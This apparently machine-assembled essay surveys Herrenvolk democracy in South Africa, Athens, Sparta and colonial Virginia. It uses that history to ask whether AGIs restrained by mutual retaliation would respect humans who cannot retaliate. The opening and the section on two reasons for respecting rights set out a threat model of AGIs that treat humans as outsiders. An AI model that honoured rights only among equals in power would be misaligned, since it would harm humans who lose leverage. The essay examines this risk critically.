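# Herrenvolk Democracy: Equality Confined to an In-Group, and Whether AGIs' Mutual Respect Would Extend to Humans

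## What Herrenvolk democracy means and why it matters for AGI

A Herrenvolk democracy is a state that is democratic for one ethnic or racial group and tyrannical for the others it rules. "Herrenvolk" is German for "master race". The usual examples are South Africa under white rule and the United States before the civil rights movement, especially its southern states. White men in both countries voted, stood for office and removed governments they disliked. The same governments ruled black people, who had little or no political say and who, in the United States, were for a long time mostly slaves.

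The idea bears on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do. One hope is that the world will contain many AGIs of similar strength instead of a single dominant one. If one AGI stole or broke its agreements, the others would act against it, so all of them would have reason to follow shared rules. In the optimistic version, those rules would also cover humans. But rules among equals do not determine who counts as an equal. A group can strictly and honestly punish theft among its members while treating everyone else's property as free to take.

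Several human societies did roughly this, some of them for centuries, so their history is some evidence, though loose, about what AGIs might do. The rulers and the ruled were all human, with much the same abilities, and the rulers usually needed the others' work. AGIs may differ from humans in ability and may not need their work.

### The definition and its South African background

The sociologist Pierre van den Berghe introduced the term "Herrenvolk democracy" in *Race and Racism* (1967). The historian Kenneth Vickery's *‘Herrenvolk’ Democracy and Egalitarianism in South Africa and the U.S. South* (1974) quotes two versions of van den Berghe's definition. One is a regime "democratic for the master race but tyrannical for the subordinate groups", and the other is a parliamentary regime that limits power and the vote, "de facto and often de jure", to the dominant group.

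In a Herrenvolk democracy, the members of the dominant group, here called the equals, must really hold democratic rights against one another, while the excluded live under the same state without them. A dictatorship that persecutes a minority does not qualify, because nobody in it has democratic rights. Exclusion can be "de facto", so a state can qualify without mentioning race in its election law if its rules keep the subordinate groups out in practice, as literacy tests and poll taxes did in the American South.

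Rhodesia, the white-ruled territory north of South Africa, is hard to classify because it gave the vote to people with enough income, property and schooling, and a small number of black Africans qualified. Michael West, a sociologist, therefore classes it apart from South Africa, but holds that the qualifications still upheld white supremacy. Chester Hunt and Lewis Walker, also sociologists, explained the difference by the size of the white population, which never exceeded five per cent of Rhodesia's total and was too small to keep citizenship wholly to itself.

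Van den Berghe had spent 22 months in South Africa in 1960 and 1961. In *South Africa* (1967), he called the country "a democracy for the Herrenvolk and a racialist colonial regime for the non-Whites". The book's first edition came out in 1965, so the idea is slightly older than the term. He wrote that only whites could sit in Parliament and that, outside the Cape Province, only whites could vote for it. In the Cape, men legally classed as Coloured (of mixed descent) could elect four white representatives on a separate roll if they met requirements for education, property and income. Government departments administered Africans, Coloureds and Indians but were not accountable to them. Whites also had a near-monopoly of arms, and non-white policemen carried clubs or occasionally spears.

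Whites meanwhile kept their elections, an opposition party and a critical English-language press. Van den Berghe thought these freedoms were weakening by the early 1960s, as the government took powers to ban newspapers and imprison people without trial. So far, however, it had used those powers against whites only when they worked with Africans and Indians against white rule.

He rejected the common comparison with Nazi Germany and found the closest parallel in the southern United States. The governing party drew its support from Afrikaners, whites of mainly Dutch descent, and admired the farming republics their ancestors had founded in the nineteenth century. He summarized its ideal as "Herrenvolk egalitarianism", with just enough central authority to keep everyone else "perpetually in the position of helots", the unfree farm population of ancient Sparta. Vickery uses the same phrase for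 equality limited to the dominant group in any sphere, including politics and economic life. Democracy and equality restricted in this way do not always occur together. On his account, whites in South Africa came close to economic equality with one another, while whites in the American South never did.

Other writers had noticed the arrangement long before it had a name. Vickery lists James Bryce's impressions of South Africa from 1900 and a comparison with the American South that Maurice Evans published in 1915. He also cites *South African native policy and the liberal spirit* (Hoernlé, 1939), a set of lectures that the philosopher R. F. A. Hoernlé gave at the University of Cape Town. Vickery cites both Hoernlé and van den Berghe to support the claim that people reconciled talk of equality with obvious inequality by classing some groups as outsiders, or even as subhuman.

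### Whom "all men" covers

That claim rests on a distinction Vickery takes from the political scientist Louis Hartz. Europeans and their settler descendants drew their democratic ideas from the Enlightenment, and "all men are equal" can be read in two ways. The inclusive reading covers every human being, so slavery violates the principle. The exclusive reading covers only the members of some category, so enslaving someone outside it breaks no rule the speaker accepts.

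Someone who holds the exclusive reading can sincerely believe in equality. I. D. MacCrone's 1937 study of race attitudes in South Africa, which Vickery quotes, gives an example. In the late eighteenth century, white farmers on the frontier of the Cape Colony took up the egalitarian ideas of the French Revolution, partly because the ideas helped them defy the Dutch trading company that governed the Cape, and partly because they suited a society in which differences of wealth among whites were small. Outside that white society, the ideas "abruptly ceased to have any validity". Some observers at the time found this paradoxical, but the farmers did not.

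More enthusiasm for equality among whites would not have helped the Khoikhoi, the indigenous herders of the region, and the evidence suggests it might have hurt them. The company was a corrupt oligarchy and the frontier was about as egalitarian as white society got, yet Vickery reports that Khoikhoi who were still independent expected better treatment from the company's men and avoided the frontier whites.

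The boundary need not be explicit. The sociologist Michael Mann argues that liberals never talked about the ethnic limits on who belonged to "the people", and that the danger remained latent for a while because the idea of rule by the people first took shape in European settings where class divided people more than ethnicity did. In such settings, people can follow a principle for generations without having to ask whom it covers.

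Writers disagree about how much the equality inside the group depends on the oppression outside it. Justin Mueller, in an essay for the Milwaukee Independent, argues for the strong view that equality within the dominant race was "premised upon rather than in contradiction with" the inequality around it. David Roediger's phrase "Herrenvolk republicanism", for the way white American workers defined their independence against black servility, suggests a similar view. Vickery claims that periods of greater democracy among whites were generally also periods of greater oppression of everyone else, often with the same politicians behind both. He thinks that in the American South the two were parts of a single social process. But timing alone cannot show that the equality needed the oppression. Showing that requires looking at what the excluded provided.

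### Ethnic democracy and ethnocracy

Herrenvolk democracy is easy to confuse with "ethnic democracy", a term with two meanings. The political scientist Juan Linz used it in 1975 for a system that is democratic for the dominant group and excludes others on the basis of ethnicity, which is the same as Herrenvolk democracy. Sammy Smooha, a sociologist at the University of Haifa, arrived at the phrase independently in 1989 and meant something milder. In his model, one ethnic nation owns and runs the state, but members of the minority are citizens who can vote and campaign for change inside and outside parliament. Their individual and collective rights are incomplete, and the state regards them as a threat and keeps some control over them. Smooha based the model on Israel and its Arab citizens, and also applies it to Northern Ireland between 1921 and 1972, where Protestants dominated a Catholic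 minority.

The geographer Oren Yiftachel, who introduced his theory of ethnocracy in 1997, uses the term for a regime that tries to extend or preserve one ethnic group's disproportionate control over a contested territory, and that allocates resources by ethnicity more than by citizenship. He denies that such a regime is democratic, even if its elections look democratic. But he distinguishes it from a Herrenvolk regime because members of the minority have significant, though partial, civil and political rights.

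Some critics think these distinctions are too generous and that the regimes differ mainly in tactics. They argue that a dominant group with a safe majority can let a minority vote without losing control, but will exclude it outright once it becomes unmanageable or stops being a minority. If they are right, letting a subordinate group vote is weak evidence of goodwill, since the dominant group may have given up very little.

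### The dispute over Israel

Scholars disagree sharply about whether the term fits Israel, which rules territories it occupied in 1967 whose Palestinian inhabitants cannot vote in Israeli elections. Ilan Pappé, Baruch Kimmerling and Meron Benvenisti have called Israel a Herrenvolk democracy for this reason, while Smooha, Ilan Peleg, Nachman Ben-Yehuda and Adi Ophir reject the description. Those who reject it disagree about what to use instead, and the candidates include liberal democracy, ethnic democracy, illiberal democracy and "hybrid regime". Yiftachel calls Israel an ethnocracy, and denies that it is either a democracy or a Herrenvolk regime.

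Whether van den Berghe's definition fits Israel depends largely on whom one counts as living under the Israeli state. Its citizens include an Arab minority with the vote, so the definition does not fit if one counts only citizens. It comes much closer if one counts everybody under Israel's de facto control, because that includes a large population that cannot vote out the government it lives under. People who agree on who can vote may still disagree about whom to count, and their answer probably depends on whether they see the occupation as a temporary military condition or as a lasting part of how the state governs.

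### Cases that fit the pattern but not the definition

Athens and Sparta had the same structure. Their citizens held real rights against one another and ruled over people who had few or none. But neither city separated citizens from subjects by race in the modern sense, and Sparta's helots were themselves Greeks. So neither was strictly a Herrenvolk democracy, and it is doubtful that Sparta was a democracy of any kind. They belong in the comparison because it concerns how equality within a group relates to the treatment of outsiders, and race is only one way to define the group.

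The dominant group doesn't have to be white either. Freed American slaves founded Liberia, and they and their descendants, the Americo-Liberians, denied the vote to the indigenous majority until 1946.

Nearly all of these polities also excluded women until late, including women of the dominant group. "Universal" suffrage in the slaveholding South meant white manhood suffrage. South Africa gave women the vote in 1930, but only white women, and van den Berghe points out that this halved the relative weight of the remaining non-white vote in the Cape. So a reform can extend equality to more people and leave those still excluded worse off.

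### Two reasons to respect a right

A person may leave someone else's property alone because the owner, the owner's friends, or a court the owner can call on would punish him for taking it. Or he may leave it alone because the owner matters, so that taking it would be wrong even if nobody could punish him.

When parties are equally strong, fear of retaliation and concern for each other lead to the same conduct, so good behaviour among equals is poor evidence of which one motivates it. When a strong party meets someone who cannot hit back, fear no longer restrains it. Concern still does if it extends to that person, but the Cape farmers are a reminder that it may not.

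The hope that AGIs will keep one another in check relies on retaliation. That is reasonable among AGIs, but it protects humans only while they, or someone acting for them, can still retaliate.

Two things make the history harder to interpret. Weak people sometimes have strong allies who can retaliate on their behalf. The strong may also treat the weak tolerably because the weak are useful to them. A slave owner has a reason to feed a slave whose work he wants, but he is not respecting a right, and his reason lasts only as long as the work is worth more to him than the food.

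Four questions help to sort out the reasons in any particular case:

- Who were the equals? The line may follow race, birth, wealth, sex or some mixture of these, and a polity may move it.
- What kept them equal? Citizens who all carry arms can defend their standing by force. Where poor or weak members kept rights that they could not have defended alone, something else was at work, which might be concern and might be the richer members' need for allies against the excluded.
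- What did the excluded supply? Rulers who want labour have a reason to keep people alive and close at hand. Rulers who want only land have a reason to be rid of them.
- Did any rights reach the excluded, and why? The excluded may have won them by their own power, an outside ally may have imposed them, or the equals may have granted them freely.

In real cases, the answer to the last question tends to be mixed. In 1828 the British government of the Cape, responding to missionaries and humanitarians, passed Ordinance 50, which ended the pass and vagrancy laws for the Coloured population and made them the legal equals of whites. They had little power to compel this, so concern for them was part of the reason. But the concern came from an imperial government that could overrule the settlers. The emancipation of the colony's slaves began in 1834, and by 1845 some 14,000 whites had left in the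 Great Trek, migrating north and eventually founding their own republics. They had other grievances, including a shortage of land, but Vickery quotes the sister of one of the leaders, who explained that the slaves' freedom had mattered less than "their being placed on an equal footing with Christians".

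## Athens and Sparta: equal citizens, slaves and helots

Unlike the white settlers at the Cape, the citizens of Athens mostly had no imperial government that could overrule them. Cleisthenes laid the foundations of their democracy in 508 BC, and they governed themselves, with a few short interruptions, until Macedon defeated them in 338 BC. No foreign power made them treat their slaves better, so any protection the slaves had came from the citizens' own decisions.

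### What Athenian citizens shared

Any adult male citizen could speak in the assembly and vote on laws, taxes and war. Athenians elected their generals but filled most other offices by lot, including the council of 500 that prepared the assembly's business, because they thought elections favoured the rich and well known. Large juries, also drawn by lot, decided lawsuits and could ruin a politician. The city paid jurors from the middle of the fifth century and men who attended the assembly from about 400 BC, so that labourers could take time off work to take part. Rich citizens kept their wealth but had to pay for festivals and warships. Incomes in Athens seem to have been fairly equal by the standards of the ancient world.

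An Athenian critic of the democracy, whom historians call the Old Oligarch, thought there was some justice in the common people's political power, because they rowed the ships that made the city powerful. But rowing cannot fully explain who held power, since foreigners and slaves rowed in the same fleets as citizens and could not vote. Military service seems to have strengthened the claims of citizens much more than those of foreigners and slaves.

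Slaves were furthest from citizenship. Above them were the metics, free foreigners who lived in Athens, paid a special tax and owed military service but could not vote. Freed slaves generally became metics, not citizens. Women of citizen families could not sit in the assembly or on juries either, but their status began to affect their children's citizenship in 451 BC, when the democracy was more than fifty years old. Pericles carried a law that year requiring a citizen to have a citizen mother as well as a citizen father.

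### How many people stood outside

The most famous figure for slavery in Athens, 400,000, is almost certainly wrong. The ancient writer Ctesicles reported a count from the late fourth century BC of 21,000 Athenians, 10,000 metics and 400,000 *oiketai*, a word that usually means household slaves. *Population Size 2* (Akrigg, 2019) explains that scholars now generally reject the last number, for reasons that go back to the philosopher David Hume. A population of 431,000 would have meant more than 170 people per square kilometre in Attica, the city's territory, and its farms could not have fed them. The figure for *oiketai* would also have meant about ten slaves for each free household. The historian Hans van Wees has tried to defend it by translating the word as "household members", which would include free women and children, but he concedes that it looks "unfeasibly high".

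The orator Hyperides spoke of 150,000 or more slaves in the silver mines and the countryside. He seems to have counted only men fit to fight, so his figure implies a total about as large as Ctesicles' and is no easier to believe. Together the two numbers suggest that Athenians of the time thought the slaves greatly outnumbered them.

Modern historians estimate the number of slaves in Athens either by working out how many citizens owned slaves or by listing the jobs that slaves did and estimating how many each job needed. A. H. M. Jones put the total at 20,000 to 30,000, A. W. Gomme at 115,000 in 431 BC, and Mogens Hansen at 66,000 to 93,000. The mines alone may have used 11,000 to 30,000 men at their busiest. Across a dozen respected estimates, the median is 78,000 and the mean 84,400. These estimates refer to different dates, and several borrow from one another, so the median is a summary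 of informed guesses.

In one reconstruction for about 330 BC, which uses a figure near the median, Athens had some 30,000 adult male citizens (115,000 people with their families), about 32,000 metics and 80,000 slaves. On those numbers, roughly one resident in seven or eight could vote.

Some Athenians of modest means also seem to have owned slaves. In one speech by Lysias, the speaker tells a jury that everyone has slaves, and in another a disabled tradesman complains that he cannot yet get one to take over his work. Jones dismissed such remarks as special pleading, and the many slaves in Greek comedy as a stage convention. Akrigg thinks the evidence is too consistent to dismiss in this way. If he is right, many of the ordinary men who voted in the assembly had a personal stake in slavery.

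### Whether citizens' freedom depended on slavery

Vickery claimed that democracy among whites tended to grow along with the oppression of everyone else. The historian Moses Finley had already made a similar claim about ancient Greece, where he saw "the advance, hand in hand, of freedom and slavery".

His argument starts with Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens early in the sixth century BC. Before Solon, on Finley's account, rich landowners lived off poor Athenians who had fallen into debt and had to work for their creditors or become their slaves. Solon cancelled debts and banned the enslavement of Athenians who could not pay. The poor could now work for themselves, but the rich still needed labour, so they bought foreigners. Finley thought this change ended a range of half-free conditions and left a simple division between slave and free, which gave the Greeks their idea of freedom.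 He counted only five societies that had rested on slavery to this extent: Athens, Rome, Brazil, the Caribbean and the American South.

Edward Harris, a historian of Greek law, thinks Solon did less than this. He argues that Solon abolished enslavement for debt but not debt bondage, in which a debtor works for his creditor until he has paid. Debt bondage seems to appear in a comedy from long after Solon, in which a slave has fallen in love with a girl who is working off a debt. Harris also argues that the nobles in the poems of Homer and Hesiod, which are older than Solon, already drew much of their income from slaves. If so, Solon's reform cannot have introduced large-scale slavery, though it may have increased the demand for foreign slaves.

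Kostas Vlassopoulos, a historian of ancient slavery, disputes the broader view of Athens as an exclusive group of male citizens living off everyone else. He thinks historians have mistaken Athenian ideals for a description of Athenian life. Free men were supposed to work only for themselves, yet citizens hired themselves out as farmhands, and citizen women worked as wet-nurses and sold ribbons in the market. He accepts that most citizens probably ran independent households, but thinks a large minority owned almost nothing and lived by selling their labour.

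Vlassopoulos also doubts that slavery by itself produced the Greek idea of freedom. Parts of Africa, Southeast Asia and the peoples of the American Northwest had large slave systems, and in most of them the opposite of a slave was a master or a kinsman rather than a free person. Christopher Joyce (2024) objects to Finley on different grounds in *The Economic Role and Legal Status of Slaves in Ancient Greece*, citing Near Eastern documents in which the legal line between slave and free is as sharp as in Athenian law. If he is right, a society did not have to be a democracy to draw that line.

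A narrower version of Finley's thesis survives these objections. The law protected poor Athenians from enslavement, and they could sit on the juries that enforced it, so they were harder to force into labour than foreigners whom traders brought to market. Citizens' rights therefore gave the rich a reason to get forced labour from elsewhere, even if slavery was much older than those rights. It is harder to show that the democracy could not have survived without slaves, since many citizens worked with their own hands.

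### Blurred status and partial protection

In daily life it was often hard to tell who was a slave. Some slaves ran shops or worked in banks, and some lived apart from their owners and paid them a share of what they earned. One team that carved columns for the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, had two citizens, two metics and two slaves. The Old Oligarch complained that an Athenian could not hit a slave who failed to make way for him, because the common people dressed no better than slaves and he might hit a citizen by mistake. Slaves were therefore safer in the street partly because they could be mistaken for citizens.

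Athens had no bureaucracy that could settle a person's legal status. When a litigant sued a man named Pancleon as a metic (a resident foreigner), Pancleon replied that he came from Plataea, a town whose refugees had received Athenian citizenship. Two people then tried to claim him as their slave, and his friends insisted that he was free. Such disputes depended on who would testify, so a slave with enough friends might pass as a citizen. A citizen might also lose his status if he had powerful enemies. Euxitheus, a former local official, lost his citizenship partly because his mother had worked as a wet-nurse, and he had to call his relatives to help him get it back. Some individuals could move between slave and citizen this way, but slaves as a class gained no rights from it.

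Athenian law allowed any citizen to prosecute a person for *hybris*, meaning violent or degrading treatment, even when the victim was a slave. Demosthenes, prosecuting a rich man who had punched him, praised the law as proof of Athenian humanity. His rival Aeschines said the lawgiver cared little about slaves, but believed that a man who got used to committing *hybris* against anyone was unfit to live among free citizens.

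Aeschines' explanation is the less flattering one, and the way the law worked tends to support it. A slave needed a citizen to bring the case for him, and historians know of no certain instance in which one did.

Athenian courts also accepted a slave's testimony only if it was given under torture. The law forbade the torture of citizens in all but exceptional circumstances, and it fined free men for offences that earned a slave a whipping. In the surviving speeches, litigants often challenge an opponent to hand over his slaves for questioning, but hardly any of these challenges ended in torture, so the practice may have been rarer than the speeches suggest. The slaves had no say in the matter. It is strange for the same legal system to forbid outrage against slaves and require their torture, unless its main purpose was to keep order among citizens.

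### Three wartime openings

Athens considered freeing or enfranchising large numbers of slaves on three occasions, all of them connected with war.

In 406 BC, late in the Peloponnesian War, a Spartan fleet trapped an Athenian one at Mytilene on Lesbos. The Athenians voted to send 110 ships, which needed about 22,000 men at roughly 200 to a ship, and manned them within thirty days by taking every man of military age, slave or free. The relief fleet won a battle off the Arginusae islands, and the city freed the slaves who had rowed in it. In Aristophanes' comedy *Frogs*, first staged the following year, a slave regrets having missed the battle, and the chorus praises the city for turning the rowers into "Plataeans". This suggests that the freed slaves received the same kind of citizenship as the refugees from Plataea. It is uncertain how many slaves benefited and how complete their citizenship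 was.

Sparta won the war in 404 BC and backed a small, violent oligarchy in Athens, the Thirty. Thrasybulus led the democrats who fought their way back through the port of Piraeus, with many metics and some slaves among them. After democracy returned in 403, he proposed citizenship for everyone who had come back with him. Archinus, another democratic leader, blocked the proposal by prosecuting it as unlawful. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, approves of this and remarks that some of the men were obviously slaves. The city later honoured some of its foreign supporters, though scholars disagree about how much it gave them.

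In 338 BC, Philip II of Macedon defeated the Athenians and their allies at Chaeronea, and the Athenians expected him to march on the city. Hyperides proposed freeing and arming the slaves and making the metics citizens. His figure of 150,000 comes from this proposal. The assembly seems to have agreed, but Philip offered mild terms and the measure never took effect. An opponent then prosecuted Hyperides for making an unlawful proposal, but the jury acquitted him. According to a later biography, he told them that the arms of Macedon had blocked his view of the law.

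The timing suggests that need mattered more than gratitude or concern. In 406 the city needed rowers before it could fight, and the slaves who rowed gained their freedom. In 403 the slaves had already fought for the democracy, and the citizens could refuse them citizenship without military consequences. In 338 the need disappeared when Philip made peace. Thrasybulus may have acted out of gratitude, but he would also have gained a large block of loyal voters, which is probably one reason Archinus wanted to stop him.

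Slaves probably served in Athenian wars much more often than these episodes suggest. Hunt (1998) argues that Herodotus, Thucydides and Xenophon neglected the role of slaves and helots because Greeks associated fighting with citizenship and a man's worth. Heavy infantrymen normally took slave attendants on campaign, and at one point the city paid a drachma a day for each soldier and another for his attendant. This routine service earned the attendants no rights, and slaves had bargaining power only in emergencies.

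A nearby enemy could also give slaves a chance to escape. Thucydides claims that more than 20,000 slaves fled after Sparta built a fort at Decelea in Attica. Akrigg treats the number as a conventional way of saying "lots", since nobody could count them, and some of the slaves may have been captured by the Spartans rather than run away. Even so, many slaves evidently thought that fleeing to the Spartans was worth the risk.

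### The envoys at Melos

In 416 BC, Athens sent a force to Melos, a small island that had stayed out of the Athenian empire, to make it submit. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, where the Athenian envoys tell the island's leaders that "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". More than two thousand years later, David Hume's account of justice gave equality of strength a similar role.

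The Melians reply that it is in Athens' own interest to preserve fair dealing, which protects everyone in danger, because Athens might fall one day and face revenge. The envoys answer that people rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power. Melos refused to surrender. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

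Thucydides, who was in exile at the time, composed this exchange. The ancient critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus could not believe that Athenian commanders would have talked like this, and the nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought Thucydides had invented the dialogue to show a conqueror's arrogance. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, finds the setting more plausible. The assembly in Athens had already voted for the expedition, and generals who disobeyed it risked exile or a fine, so they could not have gone home just because the Melians had the better moral argument. The envoys were also speaking only to the island's magistrates and ruling few, probably some dozens of men, who had refused to let them address the people. Bosworth thinks the envoys were blunt to frighten these men into accepting an offer that would have let the Melians live and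 keep their land if they paid tribute.

That may be a fair account of the envoys' purpose, but it doesn't make the principle less harsh, since the Athenians excluded justice from the discussion because they were strong enough to do so. The dialogue is weak evidence for what the envoys said, and somewhat better evidence that an Athenian could express the idea and expect his readers to recognise it. It concerns relations between cities, and no Athenian is known to have defended slavery in quite these terms. Aristotle argued instead that some people were slaves by nature, which is a claim about what the slave deserves.

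The Melians' warning nearly came true. According to Xenophon, when the Athenians heard in 405 BC that Sparta had destroyed their fleet, they feared they would suffer what they had done to Melos. When they sought peace the following year, some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens. Sparta refused, citing Athens' service to Greece in the wars against Persia.

### The Spartan Equals and the helots

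Sparta's full citizens called themselves *homoioi*, usually translated as "the Equals". They trained as soldiers, ate in common messes, and did not farm or trade. Each man had to contribute food to his mess, which came from land that helots worked for him. Sparta had kings, a council of elders and annual magistrates called ephors, but no popular courts like those in Athens, so equality among Spartans meant living the same way more than taking part in government.

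Even the shared way of life was less equal than Sparta's admirers claimed, as the historian Bret Devereaux argues on his blog ACOUP in *This. Isn’t. Sparta. Part II* (2019). The lawgiver Lycurgus probably never existed, and the story that he abolished greed and made all Spartans equal comes from writers such as Plutarch, who lived some 900 years after his supposed date.

The name "helots" probably meant "captives". In *Sparta*, Cartledge (2024) argues that helots were "state serfs", a term he takes from the historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix, mainly because only the Spartan community could free them. He admits that "serf" is an awkward word for a society without feudal lords. David Lewis, a historian of Greek slavery, argues that individual Spartans owned helots privately, which would make them slaves in the usual sense. He relies partly on the historian Ephorus, who wrote that Spartans could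 sell helots, but Cartledge does not trust that statement. Both agree that the Equals lived off the helots' work.

Helots far outnumbered Equals, but nobody knows how many helots there were. *Helots and Perioikoi* (2020), a collection of sources for students, quotes Herodotus' figure of about 8,000 Spartan men in 480 BC and Thucydides' complaint that Sparta's secrecy hid its numbers. In *Helot Numbers*, Scheidel therefore calculates how many people the land could have fed. He assumes 115,000 to 145,000 hectares of arable land, with half lying fallow each year, and a barley harvest of 650 to 900 kilograms per hectare. He subtracts a sixth for seed, a tenth for spoilage, and the share of about 30,000 Spartans, including women and children, then divides the rest by the needs of a poorly fed population.

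Estimates of the number of helots range from about 69,000 to 219,000, or between two and seven for each member of a citizen family. Scheidel thinks these figures are probably upper limits. In Athens, by contrast, citizens and their families probably outnumbered the slaves.

### A yearly war

Each year the new ephors declared war on the helots. Plutarch, citing a lost work by Aristotle, explains that this allowed Spartans to kill helots without impiety. The Spartans took religious rules unusually seriously, and they do not seem to have questioned the rule against unlawful killing. Instead, they classed the helots as enemies in war, whom the rule did not protect.

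The evidence for this custom is late. Aristotle wrote after Sparta had lost most of its helots, and Plutarch wrote more than four centuries after Aristotle. Outsiders wrote everything that survives about Spartan society, and Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, Helots and the Direction of the Agrarian Economy*, warns that ancient writers made Sparta look more exceptional than it was. But even Critias, an Athenian oligarch who admired Sparta, reported that Spartans at home kept weapons away from the helots for fear that they would seize them.

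A treaty provides better evidence of Spartan fear than any of these writers. Thucydides gives the terms of the alliance that Sparta and Athens made in 421 BC, in which Athens promises to help Sparta if "the slave population" rises. The men who drafted the treaty had no reason to exaggerate Spartan fear for literary effect, and a city does not usually ask a recent enemy for help against its own farm workers unless it is worried about them. The clause also committed democratic Athens to helping keep the helots in bondage.

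### The two thousand

Sparta's worst reported treatment of the helots is harder to confirm. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Spartans once invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward and receive their freedom. This was a test, because the first to claim freedom would presumably be the most likely to rebel. The Spartans chose about 2,000, who put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. Soon afterwards the Spartans killed them, and nobody knew how each man died. Thucydides gives no date for this. He tells the story to explain why the Spartans were glad to send 700 helots to fight in the north under their general Brasidas in 424 BC.

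Paradiso (2017), in *Spartan Suspicions and the Massacre, Again*, doubts that the killing happened on this scale, partly for practical reasons. The most likely place is the Kaiadas, a chasm near Sparta into which the Spartans threw condemned men. A study of the bones found there identified at least 46 people, mostly men aged 18 to 35. Paradiso calculates that 2,000 bodies would take up about 120 cubic metres and might have fitted. But the chasm is narrow and uneven, and the Spartans would have had to take 2,000 fit men there without their guessing why. They could have killed the men in groups at different places, but more people would then have noticed.

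Paradiso's stronger argument is that the friends and relatives of 2,000 murdered men would not have volunteered to help Sparta so soon after the murders, an idea she finds incredible. In 425 BC helots volunteered to carry food to Spartan soldiers trapped on the island of Sphacteria, in return for their freedom. A year later Sparta trained and armed the 700 who went with Brasidas, and it freed them when they came back. She thinks there may have been a smaller killing, which either the Spartans or the helots exaggerated.

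Cartledge and others accept the story. The argument from timing is weaker if the killing was much earlier, and scholars have suggested dates as far back as the 470s. People in bondage may also accept a risky offer of freedom from masters they hate, since they may never get a better one. Still, 2,000 is a round number in an undated story about an event that nobody saw, so it deserves little confidence. The case that the Spartans feared the helots doesn't depend on it.

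### Fewer Equals, and the loss of Messenia

Sparta also freed many helots, again because it needed soldiers. *Spartans and Perioikoi* (Hawkins 2011) describes how the number of Equals fell steadily through the fifth and early fourth centuries. The freed helots, whom the Spartans called *neodamodeis*, filled the gaps in the army. They did not become Equals, and their freedom came with conditions. By Aristotle's time there were fewer than a thousand full citizens, and he thought the shortage of men had destroyed the city.

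The rules of membership were part of the problem. A Spartan who could not pay his mess contribution lost his standing as an Equal, and this happened to more men as land passed into fewer hands. *Agreste genus*, a study of the helots in later centuries, estimates that perhaps as few as a hundred rich men eventually held the land. The remaining Equals never replaced the men they lost by admitting helots to their own rank. Athens, by contrast, used public money to keep its poorer citizens politically active.

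In 371 BC, Thebes defeated the Spartan army at Leuctra. In the winter of 370–369, the Theban general Epaminondas invaded and freed Messenia, the region west of Sparta where most of the helots lived. The helots in Laconia, Sparta's home territory, remained in bondage for generations, working for fewer and richer masters than before.

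## The United States: white equality, slavery and disfranchisement

Sparta dropped poor citizens from the Equals and ran short of soldiers. The historian Edmund Morgan argues in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) that the tobacco planters of colonial Virginia, by contrast, replaced most of their white labourers with African slaves and could then treat the remaining poor whites almost as equals. He calls the outcome "the marriage of slavery and freedom". The colony with the most slaves also produced many of the leading advocates of American liberty, and Virginian slaveholders held the presidency for 32 of the republic's first 36 years.

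### From servants to slaves

In the mid-seventeenth century, English servants did most of the field work in Virginia. They signed indentures, contracts to work for several years in return for their passage, and became free if they survived the term. In 1671 the governor, Sir William Berkeley, told London that the colony had more than 40,000 people, including 6,000 servants and 2,000 black slaves. About 1,500 servants arrived each year, but only two or three slave ships had come in seven years. Virtual Jamestown's *Laws on Slavery*, an online collection of the colony's statutes, includes his answers.

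Berkeley also reported that newcomers were no longer dying as they had when "not one of five" survived the first year. A planter who expected his workers to die soon had little reason to pay extra for one who would serve for life. Once workers lived longer, slaves became the better investment. But servants also lived longer, and many became free after others had taken the good land. In 1670 the assembly limited the vote to men who owned land or kept a house. The stated reason, in the text of the law reproduced on the genealogical site USGenWeb, was that voters needed "interest enough to tye them to the endeavour of the publique good".

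Six years later Nathaniel Bacon, a rich planter who had recently arrived, led a revolt against Berkeley. It began as a quarrel over how hard to fight the neighbouring Indians and became a civil war, in which the rebels burned the capital, Jamestown. Landless freedmen, servants and slaves joined Bacon's side. Allen (1978), in *Slavery, Racism, and Democracy*, cites a royal commander who found "four hundred English and Negroes in arms" at one stronghold and had to promise them freedom to get them to surrender. A hundred still refused to give up their weapons, eighty of them Africans.

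Morgan thinks the planters saw a danger that free men with "disappointed hopes" would join "slaves of desperate hope". On his account, they bought slaves because slaves were profitable, not to prevent another revolt, but the change also made the colony safer for the rich. Unlike servants, slaves did not serve out a term and then join the landless freedmen. As fewer servants came, fewer poor freedmen followed, until there were "too few free poor to matter".

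Small farmers and great planters now had much in common, since both owned land and grew tobacco. A rich man could praise equality without much fear that his own labourers would claim it, because most of them were slaves. Morgan thinks racism was also partly a deliberate policy, in which the assembly gave poor whites privileges over black people so that the two groups would not combine.

### The line in Virginia's law

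The assembly had started to separate the two groups long before the revolt. In 1640 it ordered that everyone "except negroes" should have arms. In 1661 it made any English servant who ran away with a slave serve extra time for the slave's absence as well as his own, because a slave already served for life. The rule suggests that servants and slaves were running away together.

Four laws then defined slavery. In 1662 the assembly decided that a child would be slave or free according to the mother's condition, rather than the father's as in English custom, so an Englishman's children by a slave woman became slaves. In 1667 it declared that baptism did not free a slave. In 1669 it decided that a master who killed a slave while punishing him for resistance had committed no felony, reasoning that no man would deliberately "destroy his owne estate". In 1670 it barred free black people and Indians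 from buying Christian servants.

After the revolt, the assembly further separated whites from everyone else. A law of 1691 banished any white woman who married a black man. A history on Genealogy Express (1913) describes how a county court convicted an Englishwoman named Ann Wall of "keeping company with a negro under pretense of marriage".

Virginia's slave code of 1705 gave white servants rights against their masters. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*, servants could complain to a justice about food, clothing or beatings, and a master could not whip a white Christian servant naked without a justice's order. Servants also kept any goods or money that came to them, according to the fuller text in USGenWeb's *Laws of Virginia, October 1705*. Slaves had none of these rights. The act ordered churchwardens to seize and sell the horses, cattle and hogs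 that slaves already owned, and to spend the proceeds on the parish poor. Any black or Indian person, free or not, who raised a hand against a white Christian would receive thirty lashes.

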